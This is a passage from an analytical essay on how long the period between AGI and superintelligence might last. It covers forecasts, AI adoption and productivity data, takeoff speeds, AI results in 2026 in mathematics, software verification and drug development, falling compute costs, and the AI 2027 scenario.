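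The dates have also been unstable. Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. A year after that, he and all his co-authors gave TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. They had decent reasons for each change, including errors they corrected in their own model and, later, METR's report. But they are among the most careful forecasters in the field, and within twelve months their forecasts moved from the middle of the 2031–2041 window to dates early enough that the intermediate period could end before 2031. Another report as surprising as METR's could move their forecasts as far again, in either direction.

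## How fast AI spreads through the economy

Most forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on output or jobs by now. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform economies. They expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities for decades. If they are right, people could live with widely capable AI for many years before it changes most work.

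### From a new method to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new technology affects the economy only after several stages, each with its own speed limit. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes four stages. Most of the AI examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What limits its speed |
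|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Alternating current | Large language models | Computing power, data and new ideas |
| Products | Motors that factories can buy | AI code editors | Making a product reliable enough for each kind of work |
| Early adoption | Replacing a steam engine with one big motor | People building simple apps with AI | How quickly users learn |
| Adaptation | Redesigning the factory around many small motors | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations and laws, which many people have to agree on |

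AI companies can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that releasing a product doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Such a barrier can disappear quickly, however. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply without users having to learn anything.

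Other barriers are harder to remove with a better product. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints cause the remaining delays. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems this causes.

AI could spread slowly through the economy even if its abilities keep improving. *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that no threshold of ability will have sudden economic effects, so other businesses have no reason to change their plans when a company announces AGI. The paper points out that even during the Industrial Revolution, economic growth averaged less than 3% a year, and was remarkable because it continued for decades.

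The usual precedent for AI's spread is the electric motor. *Big tech transitions are slow*, from Roots of Progress, recounts that inventors developed the motor in the late 1800s, but it took about fifty years to transform factories. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove all the machines through a shaft, so the machines had to stand along the shaft. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor achieved little. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work, which meant replacing most of the building's equipment.

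Later technologies have spread faster. According to the IMF (2025), the productivity gains from computers and communications were larger than those from steam and came sooner, which suggests that societies have become better at using new technology. AI also runs on computers that most businesses already own and, unlike electric motors, can help redesign the work. Even if AI reorganised work three times as fast as electric motors did, the process would take about 17 years, ending around 2039 if counted from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

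### How many firms use AI, and how much

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI use in producing goods and services to AI use in any business function, so later figures aren't comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey that ended in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is much higher among large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

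New technologies often spread along an S-curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. In the new Census series, this ratio has grown by a factor of about 1.65 a year. At that pace, half of US businesses would be using AI around the end of 2028, and 90% in the spring of 2033. These dates are for any use of AI, however small, since a shop that drafts one email with a chatbot counts the same in the survey as a firm whose agents write all its software.

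Other counts are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a business-spending company whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia early in the year and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The Census figure is lower partly because it gives every firm equal weight, and most firms are small.

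How much people use AI matters more than how many have tried it. More than two thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it regularly, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Surveys of people also don't measure the work that agents do on their own, and this gap will matter more as agents improve.

### Effects on jobs, productivity and output

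So far, most firms report little effect from AI. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. Both surveys predate the models released since the spring of 2026, so they don't measure those models' effects.

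The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Their impressions may be too favourable. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at US firms, found that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived.

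Output figures can also mislead because they include spending on building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that this building had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their computers was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards GDP. Including the boom's rise in share prices brings the total effect to about 0.6%. All of this comes from extra spending, so the 0.3% would be the same if the finished data centres stood idle.

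Furman left AI's direct effect on productivity out of the estimate and called the signs of it "debatable and not large". In July he said, as a rough figure, that AI might have added a total of half a percentage point to US labour productivity since 2019, according to the Chinese news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026). Productivity had grown by 2.1% a year over that time, more than 14% in all, so AI would account for only about a thirtieth of the growth.

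Furman divided firms into three groups. Most hardly use AI. Some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use it but have not yet gained much from it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and made large gains. If the other firms follow, productivity will dip and then rise, a pattern that economists call a J-curve. Furman therefore expects productivity growth to increase from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, output per hour would be 16% higher with annual growth of 1.5%, 28% higher with 2.5%, and 159% higher with 10%.

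Economists disagree about whether the gains have started. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, in a March 2026 update, treats a large upward revision of the national figures as a sign that they have. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the recent improvement mostly predates generative AI (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told Feng that US productivity fell in 2026 once he accounts for added equipment. That could still fit a J-curve, since companies have bought a lot of equipment that they don't yet use well. But any fall in productivity would fit the early part of a J-curve, so the idea will be hard to test until enough time has passed for the rise to appear.

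### Revenue at the leading AI companies

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay by Todd from spring 2026, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Todd prefers revenue to any benchmark because it is hard to fake and because businesses rarely keep paying more for something that doesn't help them.

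The share of US businesses using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's new question, grew only about 1.4-fold in eleven months, so most of the growth in revenue must have come from existing customers spending more, from individuals, or from other countries. Spending per user could still grow much further. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year in revenue, or roughly $600 for every US worker. OpenAI's median researcher uses about a thousand times that amount of AI each year, valued at the company's own prices.

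This is the best evidence against the slow-adoption view, because it suggests that firms can change how they work quite quickly once AI is good enough. But some of the revenue comes from firms that are still experimenting, like those in Furman's second group. It also can't keep growing this fast for long. At 3.2-fold a year, the two companies' revenue would equal today's US GDP, about $34 trillion, by the middle of 2031. Before then, either growth will slow sharply or AI will have transformed the economy.

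### Measuring takeoff by physical technology

Adoption figures describe AI that already exists. To compare what people expect from much stronger AI, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests asking how much it would speed up progress in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. If AI became able in 2028 to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years or so, would each calendar year then bring?

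People who accept the same starting date give very different answers.

| View | Around the time AI can do all the intellectual work | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Physical technology changes little while AI rapidly improves its own software | Centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days |
| Slow takeoff | Progress is already faster, because AI and robots have begun to automate physical work | An unrecognisable world within years |
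| No takeoff | Little change | Modestly faster progress, or just the old pace |

A simple calculation shows why the answers differ so much. Let $w$ be the share of development time that goes on physical work, such as running experiments and building prototypes, and suppose AI reduces the thinking time to almost nothing. If AI also needs $e$ times less physical work to make the same progress, then each calendar year brings

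$$n = \frac{e}{w}$$

years of progress. If physical work takes half the time and AI needs just as much of it, $n$ is 2. If it takes a tenth of the time and AI needs ten times less of it, $n$ is 100. Nobody has good measurements of either number for science as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies a low $n$, since they argue that producing new findings isn't what holds science back. A large number of AI scientists would also have to coordinate their work. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of technology that helps with this.

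Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a weaker form of it, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. Her measure avoids this by specifying exactly what the AI can do at the start.

Faster physical progress before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking would be evidence for a slow takeoff. A lack of faster progress by then would be weak evidence, because people who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect none both predict it. Weak productivity figures in 2026 and 2027 would be weak evidence for the same reason.

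### Superintelligence without broad adoption

The main objection to the slow-adoption view is that AI research doesn't need the rest of the economy to adopt AI. A few companies can use AI to build better AI while hospitals, law firms and factories change little. Measurements at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this has begun, but they don't show how far it will go. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that automated research could speed up AI progress dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers noticing. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

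Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement can't overcome limits outside the AI, such as the need for permission to run medical trials. They add that some abilities may require data from people or the real world, and that researchers who all follow the same popular ideas may miss better ones. Narayanan gives the most direct reply in his slides, where he argues that if AI now has to learn by doing, slow adoption also slows the development of new AI, because AI can't get experience of work that nobody lets it do.

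This is a good argument for abilities such as running a hospital department or negotiating over several months. It is weaker for AI research, because AI companies can supply that experience themselves by having agents work on the companies' own research. A few customers who use AI heavily could provide a lot of experience in other fields. Broad adoption would be essential only if superintelligence required practice in many workplaces that don't yet use AI and simulations couldn't replace that practice.

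Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is coherent. They think human ability comes largely from tools, so better AI makes people more capable too. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about these tasks, superintelligence in a strict sense might never arrive. But DeepMind's definition compares AI with experts who have only the tools of 2010, so better tools for people don't delay superintelligence by that definition.

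Both authors accept that rapid self-improvement could prove them wrong. Their 2025 guide said the field was nowhere close to it, and added in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan (2026) was defending the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* "unless and until" self-improvement or something like it breaks the pattern. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's later report that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled makes "nowhere close" hard to defend, although a doubling is still far from runaway growth.

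### Slow use and slow progress

Slow AI progress, slow economic effects and a deliberate slowdown could each make the years after AGI seem long. Data on adoption and productivity are mainly evidence about economic effects, and up to late 2026 they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. If these effects continue to lag behind AI's capabilities, most people's work could still look familiar in the early 2030s, even if superintelligence had already arrived.

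Adoption can affect AI capability because AI companies need customers or investors to pay for the next generation of data centres. Investors have already shown some doubt. Feng reports that the seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value on 23 July 2026, as Alphabet and Tesla reported spending more cash than they brought in. If spending on AI hardware stopped growing, a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute would take about three years longer. AI companies' revenue is a better guide to the length of the period than the share of firms using AI, because revenue helps determine how much computing power those companies can buy.

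The connection with a deliberate slowdown is more speculative. In a May 2026 article in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can misuse AI without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt it. Some harms could therefore arrive years before most of the economic benefits, which might make voters and governments more willing to restrict AI. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most such restrictions and would rather strengthen society's defences.

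## What AI short of superintelligence has achieved, and what cheaper AI would add

Individual results from 2026 are a better guide to what the best AI systems can already do than adoption surveys, which average over everyone who uses AI. All of these results came from AI short of superintelligence, so they give some idea of what a long period between AGI and superintelligence could bring.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

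In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture on which many results in theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c$ above zero.

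OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The fraction that multiplies $n$ eventually shrinks towards zero, so no fixed $c$ works. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant that the $O$ hides, it is 0.97 for a million variables and reaches 0.1 only when $n$ is a number about 6,000 digits long.

People contributed little to the discovery itself. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October without human input, generating 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement.

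Both companies' results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant, so a person still has to check that. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one above.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated that it tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT software already uses. The algorithm did add to knowledge, because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, although their conclusions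 may still be true.

AI fails to solve most problems of this kind. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts three weeks earlier that solve 372 major open problems. AI solved under 10% of the problems OpenAI gave it, which suggests it attempted more than 3,700. The low success rate matters little here, because software can reject a failed proof at almost no cost.

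### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

Developers often look for crashes by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzing finds bugs but can't show that none are left. A program that accepts up to 64 megabytes of data has about $2^{537{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, so nobody can try them all. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but writing such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

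Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs of this kind for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

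OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an Anthropic project that started with libraries and fuzz tests people had already written. The project automatically converted the tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the compiled programs meet them. The proofs come to about 180 million lines for the Rocq Prover, a proof checker similar to Lean. No team could read that much, so trust in the result depends on the checker and the specifications. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

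These fixes are useful immediately, though the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors but not wrong answers. A compression library could have such a proof and still corrupt every file. In one case, Claude proved the stronger result that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm matches the published standard.

The 123 proofs also assume a mathematical model of RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a whole program running on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Human experts guided the AI in that project. The work remaining before wide use is therefore mostly engineering, which AI can help with, though people will also need time to install the verified versions.

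### A drug for lung scarring

Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, is testing a drug called rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive disease that scars the lungs. One of the company's AI tools picked the protein to target and another designed the molecule, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. People have to do most of the remaining work, including running the trials.

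Finding the drug candidate took 18 months. The first human safety tests ended only 30 months after the search for a target began, according to AJMC, a medical journal's news service. In the next trial, 54 patients received the drug and 17 received a placebo. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 on the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. These results are encouraging, but they could be partly luck because the trial was small and short.

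Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase 3, the final stage of testing, in July. The trial will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The first patient received the drug in September, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

These figures limit how much AI could speed up drug development by improving discovery alone. The first 30 months plus another 36 to 48 from the start of Phase 3 make 66 to 78 months, not counting Phase 2. Even if AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, it would have saved at most about a quarter of the total.

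Insilico designed rentosertib years ago with specialised tools, so it doesn't show how good today's AI is at finding drugs. Because it is a single drug, it is also little evidence about whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than others. It is good evidence about the later stages of drug development, since a drug designed by a newer AI would still have to wait for trials in patients.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

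*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, covers science as a whole. The team analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists use general models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for tasks such as predicting a protein's structure.

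On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows at most about 1.2 times as much work. But Codreanu told Scientific American that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it (almost two hours out of seven) checking AI's output (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. These are self-reports, and Codreanu and colleagues recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

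A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and tests eight, so its backlog grows by two. With AI, it has fifteen ideas a month and tests nine. It is testing more than before, but its backlog now grows by six. It may also be testing better ideas, because it has more to choose from. That depends on picking well, and the study found a shift towards safer questions, which could cancel some of the benefit.

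AI companies' own studies have had similar results. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But all the scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were likely to be enthusiasts.

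Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, notes that computer scientists make up only 4.3% of the world's scientists but account for about a third of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If scientists used current AI as fully as they could, it would take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a research project, depending on the field. By simple arithmetic, this would multiply output by 1.4 to 2.1. In Anthropic's own scenarios, output roughly doubles in statistics and computer science, and rises 16-fold if AI automates the whole research process. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on automating the work that AI can't yet do.

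### Why some of this moves so much faster

The AI did its part quickly in all four cases. The cases differ mainly in how long it takes to check whether the AI was right. A computer can check a proof without waiting for anything in the outside world, while a drug trial takes years. Laboratory experiments fall in between. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much harder.

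However, the mathematical result, which took the least time, has no practical use, and the drug that might help people with a serious disease will take years to reach them. Counting AI's discoveries would therefore overstate how much ordinary life is likely to change in the early 2030s.

Institutions may also have to change before AI can help much more. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats validation as the biggest question for science funders and calls for ways to keep peer review working as AI produces more ideas. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu says that the tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery. If so, better models will eventually remove some of today's bottlenecks, such as experiments that need skilled observation but little waiting. They will do less to speed up trials that must run long enough for effects to appear.

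### Cognitive Industrialization

AI could change a great deal during the intermediate period just by getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect Cognitive Industrialization. Factories turned goods that craftsmen had made one by one into standard products with many interchangeable suppliers. Cheap AI could do the same for mental work, or at least for the kinds that today's models can do.

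Their projection leaves out growth in spending on hardware, because that might not last. It uses only better chips (about 1.5-fold a year) and better algorithms for running finished models (about threefold). Together these make the same AI workload about 4.5 times cheaper each year, which they round down to four. A workload that costs $1 billion today then costs

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^{t}}$$

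after $t$ years. That is about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and $954 in ten.

Prices have fallen even faster than this. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science fell 13-fold a year on average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold a year. The table shows how different rates would change the cost of the $1 billion workload.

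| Yearly fall | After 6 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (better chips only) | $88 million | $39 million | $17 million |
| 4-fold (DeepMind's projection) | $244,000 | $15,000 | $954 |
| 5-fold (low end of *The Price of Progress*) | $64,000 | $2,600 | $102 |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | $207 | $1.23 | Under 1 cent |

In the bottom row, a billion dollars' worth of today's AI work would cost less than a cent after a decade, which is a good reason not to extend the price trend that far. Even in the fourfold row, a run that now costs $3 million would cost about $3 by 2036. If spending on hardware also kept growing, effective compute would rise 10-billion-fold over the decade, and for every copy of an AI that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

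Some impressive work may already be cheap. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the 14 million output tokens behind Anthropic's refutation of the hypothesis would cost $700. That excludes training the model and any failed attempts, which could cost far more.

### Where lower costs help most

Lower costs help most with work that a computer can check. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at some problem succeeds, and each attempt uses $100 of computing. The table shows the cost of one success for different ways of finding out which attempt worked, both today and after six years in which the cost of computing falls by three-quarters each year. It assumes that nothing else gets cheaper.

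| Way of checking | Cost per check today | Cost of one success today | In six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $1 | $101,000 | $25 |
| An expert reads each attempt | $100 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A laboratory tests each attempt | $10,000 | $10.1 million | $10 million |

Cheaper AI nearly eliminates the cost when software checks the attempts, halves it when an expert does, and barely changes it when a laboratory does. The costs in the last two rows would fall if AI could tell in advance which attempts were promising. If it could narrow the thousand attempts down to twenty without discarding the good one, the laboratory bill would drop from $10 million to $200,000. Better judgement would therefore help much of science more than cheaper computing would, but judgement is also where AI's progress is hardest to measure.

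Genewein and colleagues also expect people to remain the bottleneck for many tasks if the best models don't improve much, but cheaper AI would still matter. Their argument doesn't depend on further breakthroughs, so it is more robust than most forecasts about the 2030s.

### What could break the projection

Falling benchmark prices may exaggerate how fast useful work is getting cheaper. Much of the fall comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI warns in an article on the cost of running models that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Models below some size may be unable to act as good general agents. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and the fastest falls were so recent that they may not continue.

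Part of the decline in prices comes from competition rather than technology. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can only push prices down to the competitive level, while innovation can keep lowering them for longer. This limit affects the 13-fold figure more than DeepMind's fourfold one, which includes no gain from competition. The fourfold figure depends instead on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved only 1.5-fold a year, the workload would still cost about $300,000 after ten years.

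Demand could also keep prices up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If demand grows faster than that, customers will bid against each other. OpenAI researchers' use of agents rose far faster in 2026, which shows that demand can grow faster than capacity, at least inside an AI company. Genewein and colleagues add that companies might use much of the new computing power for AI research or simulations instead of serving customers.

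The most important uncertainty may be whether people are content with today's AI abilities. If the best AI needed four times as much computing per task each year, the cost of using it would stay the same, however cheap older models became. An older model is fine for summarising documents, but in a contest, such as defending a network against attack, a cheap model may be useless if the other side has a better one.

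None of these problems seems likely to stop the fall in prices altogether. Even if the fourfold trend lasted only five more years, the $1 billion workload would cost about $1 million. There is strong reason to expect today's abilities to become cheap, but little basis for predicting a particular price in 2036.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a much bolder forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a tenfold speed-up. Forethought has described a similar compression for technology in general.

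The period he forecasts begins only when AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, which is nearer to TED-AI than to AGI in the median-person sense. We therefore can't use rentosertib to refute the forecast, but we can use it to see what a tenfold speed-up would involve. If a drug normally takes 66 to 78 months, not counting Phase 2, a tenth of that is seven or eight months, which is shorter than the 52 weeks for which the Phase 3 trial follows each patient. However intelligent the AI, a single drug like this one couldn't arrive ten times sooner unless regulators accepted a different kind of evidence.

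Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs don't work very well, so it takes a lot of data to detect their effects. He is partly right. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. This makes recruitment faster, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to see whether a slowly progressing disease has stopped getting worse, or whether side effects appear after a year.

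Progress could also come from running more trials at once and from choosing better drugs. If one candidate in ten succeeds now and AI raised this to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines per decade, even though each would still take years. Basic biology could speed up more than medicine, since many laboratory experiments take days or weeks.

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI of the kind he had in mind might be only one to two years away, though it could take longer. The following month, in an interview with Patel, he distinguished discovering a cure from getting it made, approved and delivered. If such AI arrives at the start of 2028, the period his forecast covers would end between 2033 and 2038. A drug project that began in January 2028 and moved at rentosertib's pace would reach approval in mid-2033 at the earliest, even if Phase 2 took no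 time. If discovery also took no time, the earliest approval date would be early 2032.

The five-year version of the forecast thus allows time for roughly one generation of new drugs, and the ten-year version for perhaps two. If AI gets much better at choosing experiments, biologists could make decades of progress in understanding biology within ten years, but it looks unlikely that the treatments patients receive will advance as much in that time without large changes to how trials work.

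### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

Cheaper AI also helps attackers. Anthropic begins its account of its software proofs by noting that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. As this gets cheaper, more people will be able to do it, including people who could never have afforded to hire an expert. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use far more AI as a result, which is one reason they think the best models might stay expensive to use.

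It is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and the companies with the strongest models can give them access first. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and many organisations take months to install updates. A proof helps because it stays valid however easy attacks become, but it covers only the properties someone chose to prove and protects only the people who run the proved version.

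## Written scenarios of the years between AGI and superintelligence

Written scenarios of the period between AGI and superintelligence are meant to show, year by year, how AI research, the economy and governments might affect each other. The period lasts about six months in the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, and about a decade in a later one by the same group. The two make similar assumptions about how AI improves AI and differ mainly in what governments do.

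### What a scenario can test

Writing a scenario is a way to check whether a chain of events is coherent. A writer who describes a ten-year global pause on AI year by year has to decide where the new chips go, who monitors them, and what happens to them if the pause ends early, all of which a simple proposal for a pause can leave out. The AI Futures Project had to answer these questions when it wrote about a pause, and its critics now argue mostly about the chips.

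A scenario can't show how probable its events are. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though it also makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call *AI 2027* one of many possible futures. They wrote it one period at a time, then discarded the first version and started again. About 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. They consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because until then they could mostly extend existing trends.

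*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, ranging from a new "AI winter" (a slump in AI progress and funding) to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test a policy against all of them.

### AI 2027: a period of months

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own AI to speed up its research. The table shows how much faster the company improves its algorithms than it could without AI.

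| Date in the story | What the company's AI can do | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Help with coding | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Nearly match the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Outperform the best human coders | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Do most of the research, with some human guidance | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform every human AI researcher | 50 times |
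| December 2027 | Outperform the best people at every mental task | Not given |

*Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary of the scenario, has AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, six to eight months later.

This length depends on research continuing to accelerate even though compute grows only at its normal pace. The story does include bottlenecks. In March 2027, the company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Progress then speeds up much more because AI also learns to choose good experiments.

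Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events their scenario places in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end, those twelve months of events would take five years, and superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031. Even this scenario therefore allows for a period of about two and a half to three and a half years between AGI and superintelligence.

During these months, AI works mainly on AI research. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself until July 2027, when it releases a cheaper one that outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. The public gets many new apps and video games that take only a month to make. A tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend, and most people dislike the company.

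By late 2026, the story's predictions about technology had proved more accurate than those about politics. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project judged that its chapter on AI taking over coding in early 2026 was very accurate. The next chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and devotes much more computing power to them, had not come true. In that chapter, China's best models are about six months behind, close to the four months that the group estimated from benchmarks. OpenBrain's security is also good enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but the group thinks Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet protect themselves even against current AI agents.

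None of this tests how long the period would last, because every step that makes it short happens in 2027. METR's report on Anthropic is the best sign so far that those steps could happen on time.

### Forethought's accelerated decade

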